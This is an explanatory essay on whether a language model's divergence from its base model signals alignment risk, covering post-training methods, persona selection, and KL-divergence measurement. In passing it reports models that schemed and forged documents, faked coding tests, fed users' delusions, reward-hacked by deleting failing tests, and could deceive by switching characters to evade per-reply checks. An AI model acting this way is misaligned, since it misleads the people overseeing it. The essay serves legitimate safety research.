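# Divergence from the base model as an indicator of alignment risk

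## What is a base model, and what does it mean for an AI to move away from it?

Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, in two phases. They first train it to predict text, mostly written by people, which produces a base model. They then train it further to act as a useful assistant, solve problems or operate software. This second phase is called post-training. Divergence from the base model is how much post-training has changed what the model produces. It matters to AI safety because a base model learns its habits from human writing, and those habits may include human norms of conduct. If post-training weakens those norms, the amount of divergence might serve as a warning.

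### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, chunks that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers outside the field, gives the example of the phrase "The study found that". A model might put 8% on "participants" as the next token, 6% on "women", 5% on "men", 3% on "students", and spread the rest over thousands of others. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

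π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Researchers call a model a policy when they view it as a probability distribution over replies. A model moves away from its base when this distribution changes. Suppose further training raises the probability of "participants" from 8% to 30%. The model has moved on that prompt, although a reader couldn't tell from a single completion, and the size of the shift doesn't show whether it was an improvement.

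In pretraining, the first phase of training, the model is given the opening of a real document and must predict the next token. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 8% gives a penalty of about 2.5, and 30% gives about 1.2. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this penalty over trillions of tokens. Most of this text comes from the web. Barolo reports that web pages make up 85.3% of Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens behind the first OLMo models, whose developers publish their data. Code, books, scientific papers and encyclopedias make up much of the rest of such collections. The training objective rewards accurate prediction equally, whether the text is a forum insult or a medical textbook, and Barolo notes that base models often reproduce misinformation and toxicity as a result.

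Predicting text well also requires some understanding of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a short story that the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference that ruins her chances. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to track what each character knows and wants. Marks and colleagues compare the base model to an author with a large cast of characters, drawn from real and fictional people and AI systems.

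### From base model to assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then goes on to list who held other offices that year, as a web page might. Tülu 3, an assistant, answers in a complete sentence about Bush's presidency and stops. Both models have the fact, but they differ in what they treat as the natural thing to write next. Barolo found the same difference between the two versions of a much smaller model, Ministral 3B. The base version treated an instruction as text to complete, while the other version responded to it as a request.

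A prompt alone can make a base model act more like an assistant. Marks and colleagues describe how Askell and colleagues, in 2021, placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a user's request, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful reply. The prompt did not change the model's parameters. Post-training makes the change in behavior permanent by updating the parameters, and developers usually combine several post-training methods.

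Supervised fine-tuning uses the same penalty as pretraining but different text. Developers collect instructions paired with good replies and train the model to predict the replies. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant, used about 13,000 demonstrations written by people. According to Barolo, modern systems often use millions, including machine-written ones. This stage teaches the model to recognise a request, keep a suitable tone and follow a format.

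In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several replies to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The language model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Direct preference optimization, a widely used shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. What the model learns depends on what the raters liked, which includes accuracy, politeness, and agreement with the user.

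Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the raters with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. The reward depends on the result, so the model can use any reasoning that works, though developers may also reward it for sticking to one language to keep the reasoning readable. Lambert puts reinforcement learning at about 5% of the compute for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and says the share is growing.

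The methods also move a model in different ways. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two objectives side by side. In simplified form, with E for an average, training lowers these quantities:

- Supervised fine-tuning: −E[log π(y | x)], where the replies y come from an outside source.
- Reinforcement learning: −E[A(x, y) log π(y | x)], where the replies y come from the model itself and A is positive for replies that score better than the model's other attempts and negative for worse ones.

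Supervised fine-tuning can train a model to produce text it would almost never have written. Reinforcement learning can only raise or lower the probability of replies that the model already produces occasionally. Each reinforcement learning step is conservative in that sense, but thousands of steps can move the model far from the base model.

Nor does post-training change everything equally. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a study of why assistants give in to a user's wrong answer, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) 

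compares an assistant with its own base model. The parts of the network that retrieve the answer were nearly the same in both. The ten components that most strongly carried the user's stated opinion had more than twice the effect in the assistant (0.116 against 0.051). The tendency to defer was there before post-training, which amplified it.

### Two claims about distance

Two separate claims link distance from the base model to safety. The anchor claim is that staying near the base model preserves human-like norms. The indicator claim is that greater distance predicts greater alignment risk. People who accept one claim tend to assume the other, but either could be true alone.

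A model's distance from its base model could predict harm even if base models are a poor guide to conduct because they reproduce the spite and errors in web text. It would do so if the training runs that move a model furthest are also the ones in which it learns to exploit flaws in the reward. Similarly, a used car's mileage predicts breakdowns whether or not the car was well built.

Even if the base model is decent, distance from it could be a poor predictor of alignment risk, because harmless changes can also move a model far from where it started. Training a model to answer every question in French would change nearly all its probabilities without changing its values. Training it to lie about one rare topic would barely affect the average distance measured over ordinary prompts. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that a penalty on drift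 from the reference model, meant to stop narrow bad training from causing broad misbehaviour, also hindered the learning of harmless tasks that differed from the model's existing habits.

A little algebra shows what it would take to join the claims. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, score a model on a skill, such as refusing dangerous requests, by the average log-probability it gives to ideal replies. Call the distribution of ideal replies D, the starting model π₀ and the further-trained model π. The loss in alignment is the average of log π₀ − log π over replies from D. Springer and colleagues assume that the starting model is already ideal, so that π₀ = D. The loss then equals KL(π₀ || π), the KL divergence between the two models, which is the average log-ratio of their probabilities. Without that assumption, the same definition gives

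loss = KL(D || π) − KL(D || π₀),

the new model's distance from the ideal minus the old model's. This is negative whenever training has brought the model closer to the ideal. Distance equals damage, then, only for a faultless starting point, and only on prompts that test the skill in question. Springer and colleagues call their assumption idealised and extend their main results to weaker conditions, but a base model fresh from the web is a long way from satisfying it.

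Fine-tuning can move a model towards safer or less safe behaviour. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B-it with the models they came from. Misalignment scores often shifted, and the amount varied with the model and the type of misbehaviour. On copyright, the average shift was towards safer behaviour in both families.

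### Human-like norms and alignment risk

Human-like norms here mean honesty, restraint and ordinary moral judgement, as shown in a model's behaviour. If an honest model's program fails its tests, the model reports the failure. A restrained model does not delete files or take over accounts when its task doesn't call for it. A model with ordinary moral judgement treats as wrong what most people would recognise as wrong. Judging a model by these norms doesn't require a view on whether it has feelings or an inner understanding of morality.

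"Human-like" can mean behaving as people do, behaving as people approve of, or reasoning in ways people can follow, and it is easy to switch between these standards without noticing. David's lukewarm reference meets the first, since people undercut rivals all the time, and a base model that wrote only generous Davids would be a worse predictor of human text. An assistant that stays patient through the fiftieth rude message meets the second by being unlike most people. The third is separate from whether the behavior is good. A fraudster's plan may be easy to follow, and a model that works through a proof in a jumble of languages and then gives a correct, honest answer has done nothing wrong, though its reasoning is harder to check. Pretraining aims directly at only the first standard, while the anchor claim needs the second, or at least enough overlap between the two.

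People also disagree about what to approve of. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examines how models weigh cultural expectations against personal preferences, and compares base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training moved Llama furthest towards allowing personal preference and Qwen slightly in that direction, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards following cultural expectations. Deferring to custom and deferring to the individual are both recognisably human, so a model can move some distance from its base model and remain within the range of human norms.

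Alignment risk is the chance that a model's dispositions lead it to act against the intentions or interests of the people it serves or affects. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe models to harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of wisdom. Lost norms would show up mainly in a model's values and judgement. A model that recommends a wrong dose because the right one was missing from its training data is dangerous, but its norms may be intact. A model that forgot some chemistry during post-training may also have intact norms.

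### Which model is the starting point?

Much of the research that reports distance from "the base" measures it from an instruct model, which has already been post-trained to act as an assistant. The neutral term for the model from which distance is measured is "reference model". The textbook chapter *Regularization* uses this term for the model from the previous training stage, which for reinforcement learning is often a model produced by supervised fine-tuning.

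The looser usage is easy to miss. Shenfeld and colleagues write about distance from the base model throughout, but their language experiments start from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. The "base" in the Gemma comparison above is also an instruct model, as the "it" in its name indicates. *DataShield* (2026), a study of how harmless-looking data can weaken safety training, calls its starting point the "pre-trained base model" in one place and the "original aligned model" in another. Springer and colleagues assume that the base model already meets its developer's alignment goals.

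It matters whether a study measures distance from the base model or from the instruct model, because an instruct model has usually learned to refuse harmful requests. If further fine-tuning removes those refusals, the model moves away from the instruct model and becomes more dangerous, but it may also have moved back towards the base model. A study that measures from the instruct model would record a large distance and more harm. That result would seem to support the anchor claim if it were taken to be about base models, even though the model may have lost only what post-training had added.

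Testing the claims properly requires models whose developers release every stage of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses several, including OLMo 2, which has checkpoints for the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization, and a final round of reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 is more useful because three lines of post-training start from the same base model: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one, RL-Zero, that applies reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first.

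Even a true base model may not reflect only human writing. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, a small Qwen base model easily handled the special formatting that marks turns in a chat, whereas the base version of Google's Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense. The most likely explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data already contained chat-formatted text. Base models can therefore differ in how closely they resemble an assistant before any post-training begins.

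## Why might staying close to the base model keep an AI safe?

The case for treating the base model as an anchor has four steps:

1. Pretraining gives a model human concepts and human norms.
2. Catastrophic strategies are rare in human text, so a base model gives them very low probability.
3. Further training that stays close to the base model keeps the norms in place and the catastrophic strategies improbable.
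4. A model that has moved a long way may have lost both protections, so distance is a sign of risk.

Different people hold different pieces of this, including people who disagree about nearly everything else in AI safety.

The claim about concepts has the widest support. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a model has to learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean very early in its development, which makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares partly agree, even though their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) predicts that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. They write in the book's online supplement that training on human data does make an AI more inclined to care about human concepts, "but this doesn't help much."

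Norms are a harder case than concepts, because a model can understand a norm without caring about it. A crime novelist has to understand honesty to write a convincing liar, and so does a model that predicts crime novels. Carlsmith acknowledges this gap with an old phrase from the alignment debate, "the genie knows but doesn't care".

How rare catastrophic strategies are depends on the context. Few documents describe a person seizing control of a power grid, but plenty of fiction describes an AI doing it. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning, a line about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the stock example of a misaligned goal in stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training rewarded that goal, and trace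 it to fictional AIs in the pretraining data.

Some situations, such as running as ten thousand simultaneous copies, have no human precedent, so a base model's predictions about them are extrapolations. Cohen and colleagues have shown formally why limiting an AI's distance from an uncertain imitator can fail in such cases.

The last step, from distance to risk, doesn't follow from the others, since harmless training can also move a model far from the base model. Still, if every nearby model is safe and some distant ones are not, learning that a model is distant raises the probability that it is harmful. The size of the increase depends on what share of distant models are harmless. If one distant model in a thousand were dangerous, an alarm based on distance would be wrong 999 times out of a thousand.

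### Small steps and strange solutions

History gives some support to the claim that staying close to the base model preserves good conduct. A question on the forum LessWrong, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, starts from a thought experiment about an "Outcome Pump", a device that makes a chosen outcome more probable by any available route. Someone in a wheelchair uses it to get their mother out of a burning building. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. According to the question, game-playing agents of the 2010s often found solutions like this, while language models seldom do. The change might be due to scale, training on human text, or the objectives used in modern reinforcement learning.

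The author pursues the last possibility through the history of those objectives. REINFORCE (1992) raised the probability of an action according to the reward that followed. Later methods tried to limit how much behaviour could change at once. The natural policy gradient (2001) measured the size of a step by its effect on action probabilities, because a tiny change in parameters can have a large effect on behaviour. Trust region policy optimization (2015) kept each new policy within a set KL divergence of the current one. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO (2017), approximated this more cheaply. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and A how much better than expected the action turned out. PPO maximises the average of

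min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where "clip" holds r within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, a good action that had a probability of 10% earns no further credit once it reaches 12%. Group relative policy optimization (2024), which scores each reply against others to the same prompt, keeps this clipping and adds a separate penalty on KL divergence from a reference model.

Suppose a model has earned reward for carrying a grandmother out through the front door and lost reward for leaving her inside. On this account, it is less likely to blow up the building to get her out, even if the explosion would score well, unless similar strategies have already succeeded in training. It could still do so, which raises the question of what early signs would show that the trend was breaking.

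The history is at least as consistent with the view that the starting point matters more than the size of the updates. Most of these limits compare a policy with its own previous version, so they restrict how far it moves in each step but not how far it moves in total. Researchers also used trust regions and PPO on game-playing agents in the 2010s, so small steps alone can't explain the difference between the two eras. A more obvious difference is that the game-playing agents typically started as random networks, and staying close to a random policy doesn't make an agent safe. If language models find fewer bizarre solutions because of where they start, that is due more to their training on human text than to the update rule.

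A reader replied to the question by doubting that the KL penalty does much to constrain a model's long-term plans. In this reader's view, the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It stops the model from producing gibberish, but the model can still write "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead naturally to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task.

Small changes in token probabilities can make a long plan much more likely. Suppose a plan takes 200 tokens, and training raises the probability of each from 90% to 95%. A reader wouldn't notice any single change, but the probability of the whole sequence rises about 50,000-fold, from one in 1.4 billion to one in 28,500. A penalty on the whole reply adds up these small shifts, but it penalizes a sequence that ends in fraud no more than an equally improbable one that ends in a better proof. Even a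 single ordinary action can have a bad outcome. Deleting a file is a common command in human-written code, but it can also be used to get rid of a test that a program keeps failing. Ideally, a penalty would limit changes in the distribution of outcomes, but comparing token probabilities doesn't measure those changes.

### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues give a different reason to expect human traits to survive post-training. According to their persona selection model, post-training selects one character, the Assistant, from the cast that the base model learned in pretraining, and refines it. In the strictest version, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating. The base model has an implicit spread of hypotheses about who is writing, and each training example shifts weight towards the characters who would have written it:

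P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character).

This would explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. A programmer who slips security holes into code without being asked is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code makes the model more likely to act as a malicious character. If the prompts ask for insecure code, the same code isn't evidence of malice, and the broad misbehaviour doesn't appear. Marks and colleagues also cite a study of GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues, which found an internal "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled the effect. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

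The model has a surprising consequence for distance. Write the base model's replies to some prompt as a mixture of characters, π₀ = w₁π₁ + w₂π₂ + …, where the weights w add up to one. Suppose that post-training selects character k outright, so that π = πₖ. The base model already gave every reply at least wₖ times the probability that character k gives it. The ratio π/π₀ can therefore never exceed 1/wₖ, and

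KL(π || π₀) ≤ log(1/wₖ).

A character with one thousandth of the weight in the base model is at most 6.9 nats away from it, however long the reply. This limit depends only on how rare the character was, so a good character and a bad one with equal weights have the same limit. If post-training only selects characters, the model's personality could therefore change completely while the distance stays small. A distance too large to be explained by selecting any plausible character would be more informative, since it would suggest that training had built something new.

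Developers may also have good reason to move away from the base model. Marks and colleagues list traits they would like an assistant to have that are uncommon in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of itself. One option is to add more characters with these traits to the pretraining data. They cite Tice and colleagues, who found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to pretraining produced better-behaved assistants, while adding descriptions of malign AIs produced worse-behaved ones. This approach changes the base model itself. The base model may also be changing unintentionally. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that new models learn from text written by and about earlier assistants, so some of the characters in a new base model are older AIs.

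It's unclear how much of a trained model's behaviour the persona account explains. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to the character. At the other end, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. People in the field picture this second view as a "shoggoth" wearing a mask.

In one experiment, post-training changed the model's predictions even for text outside the Assistant's voice, which counts against the purest simulator view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a message in the user's voice announcing a coin flip. Heads meant an easy probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, its base model typically gave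 the two outcomes about equal probability.

They also describe how a system could deceive without playing a deceptive character. For example, a base model might be able to play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play Alice in general and switch to Bob for that subject. Bob really doesn't know what happened, and each answer is one the base model might have given for an honest character. Checking each reply against the base model could easily miss the deception, because the deception comes from switching characters.

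Marks and colleagues expect much larger post-training runs to make models less like their base models and to leave more room for goals that don't belong to any character. They had not noticed the persona account becoming less accurate during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of their essay pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which training for agency has a significant effect as it comes to use more compute than pretraining.

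### What reward does to an imitator

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, sees that kind of training as the main danger in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026). He argues that a system can't do impressive things by choosing actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones. He thinks the only explanations that work in practice are imitation of skilled people and consequentialism, by which he means having desires about the future and searching for whatever actions fulfil them.

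Byrnes argues that language models behave decently because they imitate people, who are mostly not ruthless. Consequentialist training lacks this restraint. It turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", and it gives an AI that aims to make someone happy a reason to drug them. Humans are consequentialists too, but they evolved social instincts, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to give an AI an equivalent.

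Byrnes expects developers to choose consequentialism anyway, because he thinks imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know. In the comments, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to look for new sciences. To develop those sciences, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and he argues that it would have to select for what works. The influence of pretraining would shrink over the centuries until everything came from that selection.

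This is the most direct argument for treating distance from the base model as a warning, since distance would indicate how much of a model's behavior still comes from imitation. But Byrnes himself thinks superintelligence is more likely to come from a different kind of AI. If that AI learned without human text, there would be no base model to measure from.

Byrnes holds that language models get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining. A reader objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training. Byrnes was judging the models of early 2026, and this claim is the part of his argument most vulnerable to later progress. The reader also suggested that a consequentialist AI built on human imitation might end up with human-like goals, including social instincts. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, but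 not the learning process that turns one into the other. If he is right, the model would need some other way to keep learning, which would bring back the original alignment problem.

Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (2025), tested a small version of the erosion that Byrnes predicts. They used reinforcement learning to maximise a model's payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. The model learned to betray a cooperative opponent. They then gave the model other tests, including the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money, and a questionnaire on narcissism. The model was consistently more selfish than before training.

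The result fits Byrnes's account, but it fits persona selection just as well, because rewarding betrayal favours characters who betray. A better test would reward something morally neutral, such as correct proofs. If the model produced the proofs honestly, persona selection would predict little change in its character, whereas Byrnes's argument implies that strong enough pressure would still make it ruthless. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI accept that reinforcement learning can introduce unexpected misalignment. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they study whether rewarding beneficial behaviour can also make a model better outside its training tasks. If it can, two training runs could move a model equally far from the base, with one making it morally better and the other making it worse.

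### Does a safe AI need human-like motives?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that staying close to the base model ever kept an AI safe. They argue that we can infer little about an AI's drives from its good behaviour in training. Elsewhere in the book's supplement, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up preferring smooth arm movements, bright colours, or approving looks from its owner, and most likely a mixture. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour in a much more capable system.

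Yudkowsky and Soares's main comparison is with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, yet most people show no interest in sperm banks. In an informal poll, they asked more than 1,500 people if they would pay $1 to have a million children born with one of the respondent's chromosomes, the genetic equivalent of about 21,700 offspring. About 49% said no, though Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously.

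*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* cites the behaviour of current models as support. Its examples are an early version of Claude Opus 4 that schemed and forged legal documents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet faking tests in coding tasks, and chatbots that fed users' delusions. It gives the delusions particular weight because the same models readily say, when asked, that encouraging delusions is harmful, but being able to state the norm didn't make them follow it.

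These examples all come from post-trained models, so they can't show whether pretraining failed to instil human motives or later training wore those motives away. Someone who believes that staying close to the base model keeps an AI safe could cite the same examples as support.

Carlsmith breaks the book's argument into the premises that current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward, that the world such an AI would most want is worthless by human standards, and that a superintelligent AI could take over and create that world.

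Carlsmith first questions whether an AI's motives would be strange. Evolution couldn't give early humans the goal of genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model has a concept of honesty before anyone starts training it to be honest. He also complains that pessimists count every strange incident as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count the absence of incidents as evidence that it is easy. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint, noting that millions of people use AIs every day, in situations the training data never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Carlsmith adds that when models do misbehave, it is mostly for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing the task or staying in operation. He still finds it plausible that their motives are alien underneath.

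Carlsmith's main reply is that alien motives need not be fatal. The book's argument applies most strongly to an AI that pursues some long-term outcome as hard as it can, since extreme optimisation magnifies any flaw in the goal. He wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and reject "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, instead. He compares recognising and declining such actions to classifying photographs. An image classifier can identify cats reliably in new pictures even though it processes them in an inhuman way and falls for trick images that wouldn't fool a person. Asking for the most cat-like image possible is a harsher test, because the search will favour images that exploit flaws in the system's concept of a cat.

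Carlsmith makes the same point by imagining an AI that cares about an invented virtue, "schmonesty", instead of honesty. Schmonesty led to the same behaviour as honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. This AI is unsafe only if the two concepts lead to different behaviour in a situation where lying would be catastrophic. Two honest people also disagree about odd cases, and nobody concludes that one of them must be a fraud. He says Yudkowsky and Soares show that an AI's motives won't generalise perfectly, then treat this as if it meant a catastrophic failure in the cases that matter.

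One counterargument is that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations unlike its training, simply because it would have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might avoid this by raising a system's abilities only where it has no dangerous options, then testing it at that level before trusting it with more. Whether this would work depends largely on whether developers could keep dangerous options out of its reach.

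He also accepts that an AI might obey every prohibition to the letter and still find a way to gain power that none of them covers. A human-like conscience wouldn't remove this problem. The standard arguments imply that an AI that had perfect human values and pursued them single-mindedly over the long term would also take over, though it would do better things with the world afterwards. On this view, human-likeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

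Carlsmith concedes that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations, and harder to rule out that it is faking good behaviour during tests. If an AI recognised cats exactly as people do, we could guess its mistakes in advance. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange drives to refuse power, though he thinks it might work. A large distance from the base model could then be a reason to trust human intuition about a model less and test the model more, even if its motives turned out to be harmless.

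## How is distance from the base model measured?

A model can differ from its base model in the probabilities it gives to replies, its behavior on tests, its internal activity, or its stored parameters. A change in one of these doesn't always come with a change in the others. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but leaves every output the same. Saying that one model is "further from the base" than another therefore means little unless we specify which difference was measured and on which prompts.

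### Output probabilities

The standard measure for outputs is KL divergence. Write π for the trained model and π₀ for the reference model. For each possible reply y to a prompt, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, then average over replies according to how often the trained model produces them:

KL(π || π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The result is zero only if the two models assign the same probability to every reply. This version is the reverse KL, which developers use as a penalty in reinforcement learning. The forward KL, KL(π₀ || π), swaps the two models and averages over the reference model's replies.

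Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies. The base model gives each 50%, and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%.

- Reverse KL: 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.
- Forward KL: 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats.

A true distance would be the same in both directions, which is one reason Lambert calls "KL distance" a colloquial term.

The two directions of KL divergence are sensitive to different changes. Suppose the base model admits to a mistake in 1% of its replies, and training cuts this to one in a million. The forward KL is about 0.08 nats and the reverse KL is about 0.01. If training instead raises a one-in-a-million reply to 1%, the two figures swap. Forward KL is therefore better at detecting lost habits, and reverse KL at detecting new ones. Safety researchers have reason to care about both kinds of change, since a model could stop admitting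 mistakes or learn to sabotage work.

Forward KL becomes infinite if the trained model never gives a reply that the base model sometimes gives. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each model with the average of the two. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. Its value for the example above is 0.10.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

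TV = ½ Σ |π(y) − π₀(y)|.

It runs from 0 to 1, and the example scores 0.4, which means that the probability of any event, such as "the reply contains a lie", differs between the two models by at most 0.4. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates both of these measures from only the 20, 50 or 100 most likely tokens under each model. This reduces computation, but it would miss a dangerous token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million.

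The maximum density ratio is the largest value of π(y)/π₀(y) over all replies, here 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. It measures the largest relative increase in any reply's probability, regardless of how often that reply occurs. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of measures in which a parameter α sets how heavily the largest ratios count. At α = 1 the measure is KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it approaches the logarithm of the maximum density ratio.

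### Tokens and whole replies

The KL divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the replies the model writes. A drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a thousand tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses the total for the whole reply, while *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) divides by the number of tokens. The choice matters because, if post-training only selects a character, the limit on distance applies to the total, so the average per token would shrink towards zero as replies got longer.

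An average also doesn't show where the change happened. The Qwen Pilot Team's *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. On competition mathematics, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was near zero at more than 83% of token positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. The remaining positions strongly affected accuracy. Substituting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens as the base model wrote was enough to recover the gains from training, and putting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the trained model's text removed those gains.

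An older method counts how many positions have changed. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) looks up the base model's rank for the assistant's preferred token at each position, and counts the position as shifted if that rank is below third. The count is easy to interpret, but it would miss a token that was already the base model's first choice and rose from 50% to 100% probability.

### Estimating KL divergence from samples

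Nobody can calculate the exact KL divergence between two large language models, because the sum covers every possible string. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing replies from the trained model and averaging their log-ratios, a method that *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) sets out to improve. The estimates are right on average, but they are noisy and can be negative, even though the true divergence never is. In the two-reply example, nine draws in ten give log 1.8, or about 0.59, and the tenth gives log 0.2, or about −1.61. The draws average 0.37 in the long run, though no single draw is close to that value.

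The noise is worst, relative to the true value, when the models are close together. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared two bell curves with a true divergence of 0.005. The standard deviation of a single draw was 20 times that value. Schulman suggested a correction that many training libraries now use. If r is π₀(y)/π(y), the ordinary estimate is −log r, and the corrected one is

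(r − 1) − log r.

The added term averages zero over the trained model's replies, so the estimate is correct on average. The term also keeps each estimate from being negative, and it cut the standard deviation of the estimates to 1.4 times the true divergence.

The correction can fail when the models are further apart. Amini and colleagues trained a small model that wrote film reviews to write positive ones, which moved it about 6.76 nats from the base model. With one reply per prompt, the ordinary estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16. Schulman's corrected version averaged 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The trained model occasionally wrote a negative review that had been far more likely before training, which made r very large.

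Amini and colleagues' method is a Rao-Blackwellised estimator. The ordinary estimate uses only the token that the model picked at each position. The new estimator calculates the exact KL divergence over all possible tokens at that position, then adds up these values along the reply. The total is never negative. The method needs no extra runs of either model, because the software already has both models' probabilities for every possible next token. In the two-reply example, if each reply is a single token, it gives 0.37 every time. For longer text, the estimate still varies with the reply the model happens to write. On the film reviews, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11.

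The PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that Schulman's formula works only on tokens sampled from the model whose replies define the average. On other text, the formula still gives a non-negative number, but that number estimates neither direction of KL divergence.

An unbiased estimate of KL divergence can still make a faulty penalty. Shah and colleagues show that it can produce a biased gradient, which is the direction in which training adjusts the parameters. If software adds the ordinary estimate directly to the training loss, the estimate's gradient averages zero, so it doesn't consistently pull the model towards the reference model. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this set-up sometimes made training unstable. Measuring the final model's divergence therefore gives better evidence of whether it stayed close to the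 reference model than a developer's statement that the run used a KL penalty.

### The choice of prompts

KL divergence is normally averaged over prompts as well as replies, so the result can depend on the choice of prompts. Suppose that, on every prompt, the base model begins half its replies with a greeting, the trained model always does, and the two models are otherwise the same. The trained model's KL divergence from the base model is then log 2, or 0.69 nats, on every prompt.

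Suppose a different model has changed on only one prompt in a thousand, where it always takes a harmful action that the base model took one time in a thousand. Its divergence from the base model is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, on that prompt, but only 0.007 nats averaged over all prompts. By this average, the model that learned to say hello has moved a hundred times as far from the base model as this one.

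| Measure | Always greets | Rare harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Average reverse KL | 0.69 nats | 0.007 nats |
| Average total variation | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Maximum density ratio | 2 | 1,000 |

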